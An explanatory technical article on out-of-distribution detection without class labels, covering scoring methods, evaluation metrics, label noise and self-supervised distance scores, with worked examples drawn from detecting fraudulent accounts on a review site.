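# Category-free out-of-distribution detection: scoring inputs without class labels

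## The detection problem when known data has no classes

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input resembles the data used to build a machine-learning system. Inputs from the same distribution as that data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, so a classifier of cat breeds will label a photograph of a dog as a cat breed. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and Hendrycks, 2021) states that such errors badly compromise a model's reliability. The usual remedy is to use the classifier itself and treat an input as suspect when no class fits it well, but this doesn't work for systems that have no classes.

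Moderators of a customer review website might have checked several thousand accounts, found them legitimate, and now want to flag accounts unlike those. Legitimate users do not fall into agreed classes. The moderators could group them by city or by taste in restaurants, but no such grouping has an obvious bearing on fraud. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on real data of this kind in *Category-free Out-of-Distribution Node Detection with Feature Resonance*. Their Amazon dataset contains 11,944 users who reviewed musical instruments, each described by 25 numbers, and 9.5% of them are fraudulent. Another dataset, YelpChi, contains 45,954 hotel and restaurant reviews, of which 14.5% are spam. Both datasets label examples only as legitimate or not.

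A detector for such a site gives each input a score and compares it with a threshold. Here a high score means that the input looks ID, so the site accepts accounts above the threshold and sends the rest to a moderator. Some scores in the literature run the other way, with low values for ID data. In most modern detectors, a neural network first turns the input into a vector, called its representation, and the score measures a property of that vector, such as its distance from the representations of accounts known to be legitimate. The site can choose the threshold without classes or examples of fraud by setting aside some legitimate accounts during training and then picking the value that accepts 95% of them.

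### What counts as a difference

An input can differ from the ID data in class or in style. Suppose the ID data are colour photographs of two cat breeds, Ragdoll and Sphynx. A photograph of a dog belongs to a new class, while a pencil sketch of a Ragdoll belongs to a known class but has a new style. The sketch may still be further from the training photographs in pixel values than the dog photograph is. Rejecting the sketch is a mistake if the goal is a breed classifier that works on sketches, but not if the goal is to catch any unfamiliar input.

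Labels help to draw this line. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on detection in graphs, treats test data as ID when both the distribution of the inputs and the distribution of labels given the inputs match the training data. The sketch fails the first condition but more or less meets the second. Without labels, the second condition can't be applied. A legitimate customer who begins writing in Portuguese and a fraudster who copies other people's reviews both differ from the known accounts, and the data from those accounts doesn't show that the first difference is harmless. Whoever assembles the known data or the benchmark has to decide which differences matter through the examples they choose.

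OOD inputs also vary in how much they differ from the ID data. Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, illustrate this with the same two cat breeds. Scottish Fold cats are near OOD because they resemble the ID cats so closely that a network trained without labels may give both indistinguishable representations. Dogs are far OOD, and the same network may separate them from the ID cats without labels. The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) likewise uses "far" only for samples clearly distinct from the ID distribution. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds adjacent OOD, which comes from held-out classes of the ID dataset and can overlap heavily with the ID data. A detector that performs well on far OOD may therefore still perform poorly on near or adjacent OOD.

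### The problem with labels and without them

Du and colleagues state the two versions of the task side by side. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the space of inputs and $\mathcal{Y} = \{1, \dots, c\}$ the set of ID classes. In the labelled problem, the training data are pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$, drawn independently from a joint distribution over inputs and labels. The aim is to learn a function

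$$g: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y} \cup \{\text{ood}\}$$

which assigns an ID input to one of the $c$ classes and returns "ood" for an input from some other distribution with an unknown class. One function thus does two jobs, classifying and rejecting.

In the unlabelled problem, the training data are only $x_1, \dots, x_N$, drawn from $\mathbb{P}_{\mathrm{id}}$, the joint distribution with the labels dropped. The function $g$ now has two possible outputs, ID and OOD. The word "unlabelled" can mislead, because someone still had to establish that every $x_i$ in the training set is ID. On the review site, the moderators did this. Neither the labelled nor the unlabelled problem provides OOD examples for training.

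Du and colleagues note that the unlabelled problem matches classical anomaly detection, which may treat the whole in-distribution (ID) dataset as a single class. One-class classification, which learns the boundary of one class from examples of that class alone, is very nearly the same idea. The terms vary more than the mathematics; *Generative Semisupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, for instance, trains a one-class classifier on known normal examples and calls this semi-supervised anomaly detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), dates the term "OOD detection" to 2017 and puts the task in one framework with anomaly detection, novelty detection, open set recognition and outlier detection. These fields had developed in isolation, and small differences in their definitions often confuse readers.

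Some of those differences have consequences. In unsupervised outlier detection, nobody has verified that any example is normal, so the method looks for unusual examples in a mixed dataset. An anomaly detector may also look for rare examples that are each unusual in a different way, whereas OOD data can be plentiful and uniform, as when a shop adds a whole new class of product to its catalogue. Yang, Zhao and colleagues use this contrast to argue that anomaly detectors for graphs pick up general anomalies and struggle to tell them from OOD examples. The contrast seems weak in their own fraud data, because fraudulent reviewers are OOD by their definition but would also count as anomalies under almost any definition.

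### Where "category-free" comes from

The name comes from Gong and Sun (2024), who introduced a detector called EnergyDef in *An Energy-Centric Framework for Category-Free Out-of-Distribution Node Detection in Graphs*. Yang and colleagues adopted the term and used Gong and Sun's datasets, prepared in the same way. They define the task as identifying whether each example in a mixed collection comes from an ID or an OOD distribution. The definition doesn't specify what the method may train on, so that has to come from the experimental set-up.

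Class labels can be missing for two reasons. Sometimes classes exist but nobody has recorded them, and Yang and colleagues mention annotation costs, a lack of expertise, and privacy as reasons. In other cases, no sensible classes exist. The NeurIPS version of their work, *Harnessing Feature Resonance under Arbitrary Target Alignment for Out-of-Distribution Node Detection* (2025), drops "category-free" from the title and gives more weight to this second case, in which the classification task is "ill-defined or absent".

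In two of their first five datasets, the known data has recorded classes. Squirrel consists of 5,201 Wikipedia articles in five classes, one of which serves as OOD, and WikiCS has 11,701 computer-science articles in ten classes, two of them OOD. The detector never receives the class labels, but it may do well by rediscovering the classes. YelpChi, Amazon and a Reddit dataset of normal and banned users have no recorded classes to rediscover. Success on WikiCS is therefore weaker evidence that a method would work on the review site than success on YelpChi or Amazon.

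All five datasets are graphs, and much of the work described as category-free also deals with graphs. A graph is a set of items, called nodes, some pairs of which are linked by edges. On a review site, the nodes might be users, with an edge between two users who reviewed the same product. A graph neural network computes a vector for each node, called its representation, in layers. Each layer combines the current vectors of the node and its neighbours, for example by averaging them, and passes the result through a trained function to get the node's new vector. After two layers, a node's representation also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. Detectors built for photographs usually assume that inputs are independent of one another. *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out that earlier work on energy scores, a family of scores computed from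 a classifier's outputs, mostly made the same assumption. It doesn't hold for linked nodes. In the Amazon graph, a user has about 800 neighbours on average, so a fraudster who links to many honest users will tend to get a representation like theirs.

### What a method may use in place of class labels

A method without class labels can still draw on a good deal of human knowledge, and methods differ widely in how much they take.

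Detectors are most often given a set of known ID data. Yang and colleagues train the detector on 40% of the ID nodes, which on Amazon is about 4,300 users known to be legitimate. A method that uses only this set faces the unlabelled problem of Du and colleagues. It has no examples of fraud, so it must treat every direction away from the known users as equally suspicious, except where the network's design favours some directions.

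Wild data is an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD examples, such as the stream of accounts that no moderator has yet checked. Yang and colleagues describe it with a model from robust statistics, Huber's contamination model:

$$W = \pi\,Q + (1 - \pi)\,\mathbb{P}_{\mathrm{id}}, \qquad 0 < \pi \le 1.$$

Here $W$ is the distribution of the wild data and $Q$ is that of the OOD data. Each wild example comes from $Q$ with probability $\pi$ and from the ID distribution otherwise. If $\pi$ is 0.1, about one unchecked account in ten is fraudulent, though the site does not know the figure or which accounts they are. Because wild data contains a sample of the OOD data that the detector must detect, a method can compare the mixture with the known ID set and look for what is more common in the mixture. In the graph experiments, the method also has access during training to the features of the nodes on which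 researchers later test it. This setup is reasonable for a site that wants to clean up its existing accounts, but the results are less informative about a kind of fraud that first appears next month.

A binary validation set consists of held-out examples marked ID or OOD, which developers use to choose settings. Yang and colleagues use theirs to pick the point in training at which their score best separates the two groups. The score is based on feature resonance, the reported tendency of the features of unseen ID inputs to move more than those of OOD inputs while a model trains on known ID data. They rightly say that the validation set contains no class labels, but it does contain confirmed OOD examples, which the unlabelled problem of Du and colleagues does not provide. Yang and colleagues split the nodes left over from training between validation and testing in a ratio of one to two, with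 the same proportion of OOD nodes in each part. With this split, the Amazon validation set holds about 380 users already identified as fraudulent. The operators of a new site would have no such list, and those of an older site with one could consider training an ordinary fraud classifier on it.

Some methods start from a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a large body of other data. That training may have included labels or captions, so "no labels" then means no labels for the present ID data. If the model connects inputs with text, a developer can also supply class names. *GLIP-OOD* (2025) does this on graphs, with a model that matches any node to one of the names on a list. Given the names of all ID and OOD classes but no labelled nodes, the model outperformed many supervised methods that had numerous labelled ID nodes. The names of OOD classes are rarely known in advance,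 so a more practical variant receives only the ID names and generates substitutes for the OOD names from unlabelled data. Both versions require somebody to know what the ID classes are, and the review site has no list of the kinds of honest customer.

These resources suit different situations, and methods that use different ones are hard to compare. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the competing anomaly detectors train only on the known ID nodes where their design allows it, while the group's own method also learns from wild nodes. Any performance gap may therefore come partly from the additional data rather than from a better scoring function.

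### Measuring a detector

Researchers mostly report three numbers, all of which we can compute from a small example. Suppose four ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and three OOD inputs score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. The example has 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The ID inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all three OOD inputs, the one at 0.6 scores higher than two, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than one. The ID input therefore scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 75%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

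FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only four ID inputs, the detector must accept all four to reach 95%, so the threshold is 0.3. It then also accepts two of the three OOD inputs, those at 0.7 and 0.4, which makes FPR95 67%. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID inputs. Raising the lowest ID score from 0.3 to 0.5 halves FPR95 to 33% but increases AUROC only from 75% to 83%. FPR95 is often more informative than AUROC for a site that must not turn away honest customers.

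AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes precision and recall as the site flags inputs from the lowest score upwards. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of all OOD inputs flagged so far. In the example, the site catches the first OOD input with its first flag (precision 1/1), the second with its third (2/3) and the last with its fifth (3/5). The average of these precisions, a standard way to compute the area, is about 76%.

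Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common OOD inputs are, because flagging inputs at random gives a precision equal to the OOD share of the data. Yang and colleagues tested the local outlier factor, an older method that compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. Its AUROC was a little higher on Reddit than on Squirrel (57.88% against 51.85%), but its AUPR was much lower (6.95% against 29.87%). OOD nodes make up 3.3% of the Reddit dataset and 20% of the Squirrel one.

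## What a trained classifier gives a detector

A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers for each input, one per class. Researchers call these numbers logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for input $x$. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which is small when the network assigns the correct class $y$ a high probability. Most detectors built on a classifier are post hoc, meaning they leave the trained network unchanged and compute a score from quantities it already provides.

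### Four scores from one network

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the predicted class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed it for detecting both OOD inputs and ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a three-class network gives an input the logits (4, 1, 0). Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so the maximum probability is 54.6/58.3, or about 0.94. For the logits (1, 0.9, 0.8), the same calculation gives about 0.37, barely above the 0.33 of a uniform guess. The detector treats such a low value as a sign that the input is OOD.

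Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used the logits without normalizing them. Leaving out an optional temperature setting, their score is the negative energy

$$-E(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}.$$

For the two example inputs, the negative energy is log 58.3 ≈ 4.07 and log 7.40 ≈ 2.00. Adding 10 to every logit raises the negative energy by 10 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue that the overall size of the logits is useful because it tends to be larger for ID inputs. In their example, a network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An ID photograph and a picture of a house number got maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

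Across six OOD datasets, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell slightly on the house-number dataset. Liu and colleagues describe the energy as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs. Cross-entropy training doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same number to all the logits of an input changes its energy but not its loss. The score therefore depends on how training happens to set the overall level of the logits.

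The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), uses the network's features $h(x)$, usually the vector just before the logits. The method averages the features of each class to get a mean $\mu_c$. It also estimates one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how much features vary around their class mean in each direction. The score is

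$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\,(h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c).$$

If features vary around their class mean with variance 4 in one direction and 1 in another, an input two units from the nearest mean scores −1 in the first direction and −4 in the second. The original method also alters each input slightly to raise its score and combines scores from several layers, using weights from a logistic regression.

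Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, introduced GradNorm, which uses the gradient, the vector of derivatives that training would use to update the weights. The method measures how far the prediction is from the uniform distribution $u = (1/K, \dots, 1/K)$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It then differentiates this divergence with respect to the last layer's weights $W$ and adds up the absolute values. The derivative with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p(c \mid x) - 1/K$, and each logit is a weighted sum of features, so the score splits into a product:

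$$S(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid x))}{\partial W} \right\rVert_1 = \Big(\sum_i |h_i(x)|\Big)\Big(\sum_{c} \big|p(c \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{K}\big|\Big).$$

The factor computed from the probabilities is about 1.21 for the logits (4, 1, 0) and 0.07 for (1, 0.9, 0.8). Huang and colleagues call GradNorm "label-agnostic" because it needs no label for the input it scores, but training the classifier still requires labels. They tested it on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The average FPR95 over four OOD datasets was 54.70% for GradNorm, 71.03% for energy, 76.96% for maximum softmax probability and 81.69% for the Mahalanobis distance.

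### With only one class

If the moderators of the review site gave every legitimate account the same label, a classifier trained on those accounts would learn nothing. With $K = 1$, the softmax divides an exponential by itself and returns 1 for every input, including fraudulent accounts and random noise. The cross-entropy is then $-\log 1 = 0$ for any weights, so its gradient is also zero and training on this loss leaves the weights unchanged. The formula that Liu and colleagues derive for this gradient also gives zero, because the term for the correct class contains the factor $1 - p(y \mid x)$, which is zero, and there are no terms for other classes.

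With a single logit, the maximum softmax probability is 1 for every account and GradNorm is 0. The energy score still varies, because the log-sum-exp of a single logit is that logit, but training has given the logit no connection to the known accounts. The Mahalanobis distance can still be computed, using one mean for all the data, but it can be badly misleading when the data form several groups. Suppose a one-dimensional feature has two equally large groups, centred at −5 and 5, each with variance 1. With labels, an input at 0 has a squared distance of 25 from the nearest mean and looks clearly OOD. Without labels, the overall mean is 0 and the variance is 26, so the input at 0 gets the best possible score, 0, while an input at the centre of either group scores about −0.96.

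Without class labels, a detector loses the classifier outputs that some scores are computed from and the features that class training would have shaped. A nearest-neighbour score measures the distance from an input's features to those of the closest known in-distribution (ID) examples. This calculation doesn't use classes, so the score loses only the class-trained features and can work with features from any other source.

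A score computed without labels can still depend heavily on them through the features. In *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a loss that pulls together the representations of images with the same label, then scored inputs by nearest neighbours. The average FPR95 was 21.06% with clean labels, 33.84% when 10% of the labels were randomly wrong and 49.70% when half were wrong. Wrong labels pull unrelated images together, which missing labels would not do, so a network trained on a sensible task without labels could do better than these numbers suggest.

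### The argument that classifiers answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that classifiers are a poor basis for detection, which would make losing the classifier matter less. A network trained to tell cats from dogs needs only the features that separate cats from dogs. If an airplane has some of these features, the network may confidently label it as a cat or a dog. Scores based on logits measure uncertainty about which known class is correct, and scores based on features measure distance from the training features. Li and colleagues point out that neither quantity is the probability that an input came from a different distribution.

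The extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), supports this with small experiments that isolate each failure. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached about 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the ID data with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it did real trucks. Detectors can also mistake ID inputs for OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should spread its probability over several labels. On these photographs, logit-based scores reached an AUROC of only about 60% against ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the 1,000 used for training.

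Failures in three-class networks are unsurprising, since their training does little to teach them what distinguishes a cat from a dog. But Li and colleagues also tested 14 larger models with ImageNet as the ID data and three OOD datasets, and maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. The problem extends to text. A language model that classified the relation between two sentences with 96.3% accuracy accepted as in-distribution about 95% of the inputs from a dataset of image captions, and between 83% and 88% of those from a question-answering dataset, depending on the score.

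To find out whether better scores could fix this, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on ID and OOD features, which no real detector could do. They call the error of this "oracle" irreducible. Even for the largest model tested, which was trained on unlabeled internet-scale data, this error was above 5% on ImageNet-OOD. "Irreducible" seems too strong, since a linear classifier can miss differences a curved boundary would catch, and earlier layers may hold information that the final layer's features lack. Features also improve with scale. The FPR95 of maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-OOD was 83% for the small ResNet-18 network and 56% for the largest model.

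A more serious difficulty is knowing which features to use. Li and colleagues used OOD examples to choose the most useful directions in feature space, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. This problem isn't specific to classifiers, since a detector for the review site would also have no OOD examples to guide the choice.

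*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) states that the best possible OOD score is the ratio $p_{\mathrm{ood}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{id}}(x)$, where $p_{\mathrm{ood}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{id}}$ are the densities of the OOD and ID data. A classifier's uncertainty doesn't track this ratio, but a perfect model of the ID data doesn't determine it either. Li and colleagues give an example in which ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model of the ID density gives −3 a higher OOD score than 2, although −3 is far more likely to be ID. Ranking inputs by that density gives an AUROC of about 86%, whereas giving larger values higher OOD scores yields 92%. Replacing the classifier with a density model therefore doesn't remove the objection.

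Density models can also capture details that are irrelevant to detection. Li and colleagues imagine ID data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is may give any dog a density 100 times lower than any cat, which doesn't help detect other animals. The detector needs a representation that ignores breed. Training on the labels "cat" and "dog" would encourage such a representation, so the example also supports using labels.

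The usual fixes have limited benefit. Li and colleagues added the maximum softmax probability to the Mahalanobis score and found gains on a texture dataset but no clear advantage on two others. Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having limited data. This uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, even though OOD inputs remain OOD. An extra "other" class works when its training examples resemble the OOD inputs seen later. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognized bottles and cans as OOD but failed on hamsters and mice.

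*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) uses this argument to reject OOD detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty, though it still reports results on the task. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a different problem, near-OOD benchmarks in which the supposedly unknown class was in the training data. Such leaks make some benchmark results unreliable, but they do not remove the objection to classifier scores.

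The best defence of classifier scores is that users often have a goal other than detecting OOD inputs. Someone who runs a classifier may mainly want to avoid acting on wrong predictions, whether the input is OOD or a difficult ID case. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that the optimal score changes when detection is tied to the classifier's own task. Doubt about the label is then directly relevant. This defence doesn't apply to the review site, which makes no class predictions.

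### When the labels are unreliable

Even when class labels exist, they may be wrong. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) measured how wrong labels affect 20 post-hoc detectors. They trained three types of network on 22 sets of labels: four clean, six with real labelling errors and twelve with artificial errors at matching rates. With three random seeds and two saved versions of each network, this made 396 classifiers, which they tested on seven OOD datasets.

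The median AUROC across all models and detectors fell by more than 5% when only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. The table gives AUROC in per cent on CIFAR-10 for the four scores above and for nearest neighbours. Each number comes from the best of the 18 classifiers trained on that set of labels, so typical results are worse.

| Score | Clean labels | Human labels, 40% wrong | Uniform random errors, 40% wrong |
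|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 91.3 | 82.5 | 80.1 |
| Energy | 91.3 | 83.0 | 77.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.1 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| GradNorm | 86.2 | 84.1 | 72.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.6 | 86.3 | 84.1 |

Uniform random labeling errors harmed most detectors more than human labeling errors did. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that human errors concentrate on certain classes and images, so a network can stay confident about the rest. Detectors that measure distances between features handled these errors best overall.

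Much of the loss in detection performance comes from ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For maximum softmax probability, the median AUROC for separating misclassified ID inputs from OOD inputs was about 50%, which is chance. The overall AUROC is the average of the values for correctly and incorrectly classified ID inputs, weighted by their frequency. If these values are 90% and 50%, a classifier with 95% accuracy gives an overall AUROC of 88%, and one with 60% accuracy gives 74%. A detector can therefore have a high overall AUROC on an easy dataset mainly because the classifier makes few mistakes there. Only four of the 20 methods had a median of at least 60% on the misclassified inputs, and all four use features.

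Later work has tried to make training less sensitive to wrong labels. Al Azad and Ibrahim combined a loss that corrects for wrong labels with a step that keeps only the main shared patterns in the features. With half the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, their method had an average FPR95 of 27.34%, against 31.35% for the best competitor. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, found that methods designed to classify well despite wrong labels don't necessarily help detection. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, two of these methods had similar accuracy with half the labels corrupted, 74.6% and 77.0%, but their AUROCs on near OOD data were 47.8% and 77.4%. Most of these results come from single training runs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap. On a food dataset with real labelling errors, however, the most accurate method was also the best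 at detection.

### Classifier scores in 2025 and 2026

Good labels and high accuracy don't guarantee good detection either. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, applied 21 detectors to 56 networks with the same architecture, trained on ImageNet in different ways. Up to the standard network's 76% accuracy, more accurate networks tended to be better for detection (rank correlation 0.38). Above 76%, the correlation was −0.08, so extra accuracy brought no benefit and perhaps a slight loss. Some training methods that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of images, also compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, which makes ID and OOD inputs overlap more.

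Krumpl and colleagues confirmed that maximum softmax probability is worse at separating misclassified ID inputs from OOD data, though the problem was smaller than in the label-noise study. Its AUROC against OOD data was 90.72% for correctly classified ID inputs and 67.70% for misclassified ones. Nearest neighbours reached 83.96% on the misclassified inputs. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of network or detector alone. They used a binary validation set to tune the detectors that have adjustable settings.

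This dependence on the network may explain why rankings change so much. The Mahalanobis distance came last in Huang and colleagues' 2021 ImageNet comparison. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark whose OOD images come from ImageNet's own validation set, a score from the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every network. *SABRE* (2026), which presents a system for choosing among detectors, questions whether good benchmark performance carries over to deployment at all.

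One response is to combine scores. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines the energy score with a measure of how close an input is to a change of predicted class and a measure of how stable the prediction is when the image is transformed. On four ImageNet-scale networks, the combination had the best average AUROC in a comparison with 15 post-hoc baselines when inputs had been altered to mislead the classifier. On standard benchmarks, it was only competitive.

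Inputs that resemble the known classes remain difficult for all these methods. *BootOOD* (2025) observes that post-hoc scores often stop improving on such data. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, none of the 21 detectors had an FPR95 below 64.4% with any network. The network that did best on other datasets, with an average FPR95 of 21.2%, had an FPR95 of 65.0% there.

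## Distances between representations learned without labels

A distance score can use features from any source, including self-supervised learning, which needs no class labels. Self-supervised learning trains a network on a task made from the data itself, such as matching two altered copies of one photograph. Researchers call this a surrogate task because it replaces predicting class labels.

To build such a detector, the developer first trains an encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a representation, on the surrogate task. The encoder then computes representations for the known ID set, and the developer stores either all of them or a summary, such as their mean and covariance. For each new input, the detector measures how far its representation lies from the stored representations or their summary. Finally, the developer sets the threshold on held-out ID inputs. Each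 stored example is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so a threshold based on stored examples would reject far too many new ID inputs.

### What the encoder learns to ignore

The best-known surrogate task for images is contrastive learning, in which an encoder learns to recognize that two altered copies came from the same image. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, and Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, both built detectors on a version of it called SimCLR. SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two randomly altered copies of each. The encoder and a small extra network, the projection head, turn copy $i$ into a vector $u_i$ of length 1. If copies $i$ and $j$ come from the same image, the loss for copy $i$ is

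$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{u_i^\top u_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{u_i^\top u_k/\tau}},$$

and training reduces the average over all $2N$ copies. The product $u_i^\top u_k$ is the cosine similarity of two copies, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

With two images there are four copies. If copy $i$ has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to the other two, a temperature of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.34. If its similarity to the other two is 0.8, the loss rises to 0.97. The network therefore lowers the loss by bringing partners together and pushing other images away. The formula is a cross-entropy in which each image is its own class, so it can still train the network when all the known data share one label.

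The network can reduce the loss by discarding whatever the alterations change. Tack and colleagues tested different alterations on CIFAR-10, using one class as ID data and the other nine as OOD, and averaging over the ten choices of ID class. The AUROC was 87.9% with SimCLR's usual alterations, which are cropping, flipping, changing the colours and converting to grey. It fell to 78.8% without the colour changes and to 55.7%, not far above chance, without cropping. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder that never sees colours change can match them by colour and learn little about shape. Adding alterations can also lower the AUROC, which fell to 76.5% when the encoder had to match pictures with rotated copies of themselves.

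Choosing the alterations therefore adds human knowledge about which differences matter, even though nobody labels anything. Moderators of the review site could make altered copies of an account by hiding some of its reviews or shifting their posting times. If they shift the times, the encoder learns to ignore timing, so an account that posts forty reviews in one night may look ordinary.

### SSD and the Mahalanobis distance

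SSD trains an encoder $f$ with the contrastive loss, discards the projection head and scales each representation to length 1, so that $z = f(x)/\lVert f(x)\rVert$. It can divide the known ID set into clusters, each with its own mean $\mu_m$ and covariance $\Sigma_m$. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest cluster:

$$s(x) = \min_m \,(z - \mu_m)^\top \Sigma_m^{-1} (z - \mu_m).$$

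Low values indicate ID inputs. In their main experiments, Sehwag and colleagues used a single cluster, so the detector compares every input with one global mean.

A point in the empty region between two groups can then look normal, in two dimensions as in the earlier one-dimensional example. Suppose the ID data form two clusters of equal size centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with variance 0.25 along each axis. The midpoint (0, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 3/0.5 = 6 from either cluster but 0 from the global mean. The global variance along the first axis is 9 + 0.25 = 9.25, so each cluster centre is at a distance of $3/\sqrt{9.25} \approx 0.99$ from the global mean, farther than the empty midpoint.

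The global distance still detects some OOD inputs. The point (0, 3) also lies outside both clusters, and its distance from the global mean is 6 because the variance along the second axis is only 0.25. A single mean and covariance work when an OOD input differs from the ID data in a direction where ID examples hardly vary, but they miss inputs that fall between groups. A nearest-neighbour score detects both (0, 3) and the midpoint between the clusters. With 1,000 stored examples per cluster, the example closest to the midpoint would typically be about 1.4 away, while an input at the centre of a cluster would almost always have a neighbour within 0.05.

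Despite this example, Sehwag and colleagues got their best results with a single cluster on features from the encoder's last block. This is probably because these features have about two thousand dimensions, and an image that falls between ID groups in some of them will often stand out in others. Consistent with this, the directions in which CIFAR-10 images varied most were the least useful for separating them from CIFAR-100 images. Networks trained on class labels did better with more clusters, presumably because that training gathers each class into a tight group.

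The table gives AUROC in per cent for a ResNet-50 trained in three ways, with inputs scored by Mahalanobis distance in each case. The last column shows SSD+, a version in which the contrastive loss treats all images of the same class as positive pairs.

| ID data | OOD data | Contrastive, no labels | Classifier, labels | Contrastive, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
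| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.6 | 55.3 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 94.9 | 94.5 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 82.9 | 98.8 | 81.2 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.8 | 84.0 | 92.4 |

These results undermined the assumption that good detection requires labels, though some of the comparisons favour SSD. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the Mahalanobis distance works poorly for the classifier. Maximum softmax probability reached 78.0% on a network of the same kind, well above SSD's 69.6%. STL-10 has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but only 5,000 labelled training images, which puts a classifier at a disadvantage. SSD could also use the dataset's unlabelled images, and adding 10,000 of them raised its AUROC with CIFAR-100 as OOD data from 94.7% to 99.4%. The ImageNet results are inconclusive because the two methods' scores are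 swapped between the main text and the appendix. On textures, for instance, SSD scores 95.4% in one and 85.4% in the other.

Sehwag and colleagues also tested a version that receives one or five examples from each OOD class. It fits a second mean and covariance to these examples and subtracts the distance to them from the distance to the ID data. Five examples per class raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 69.6% to 78.3%. This version needs confirmed OOD examples, so a review site could use it only after catching a few fraudsters.

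### CSI and alterations that create outliers

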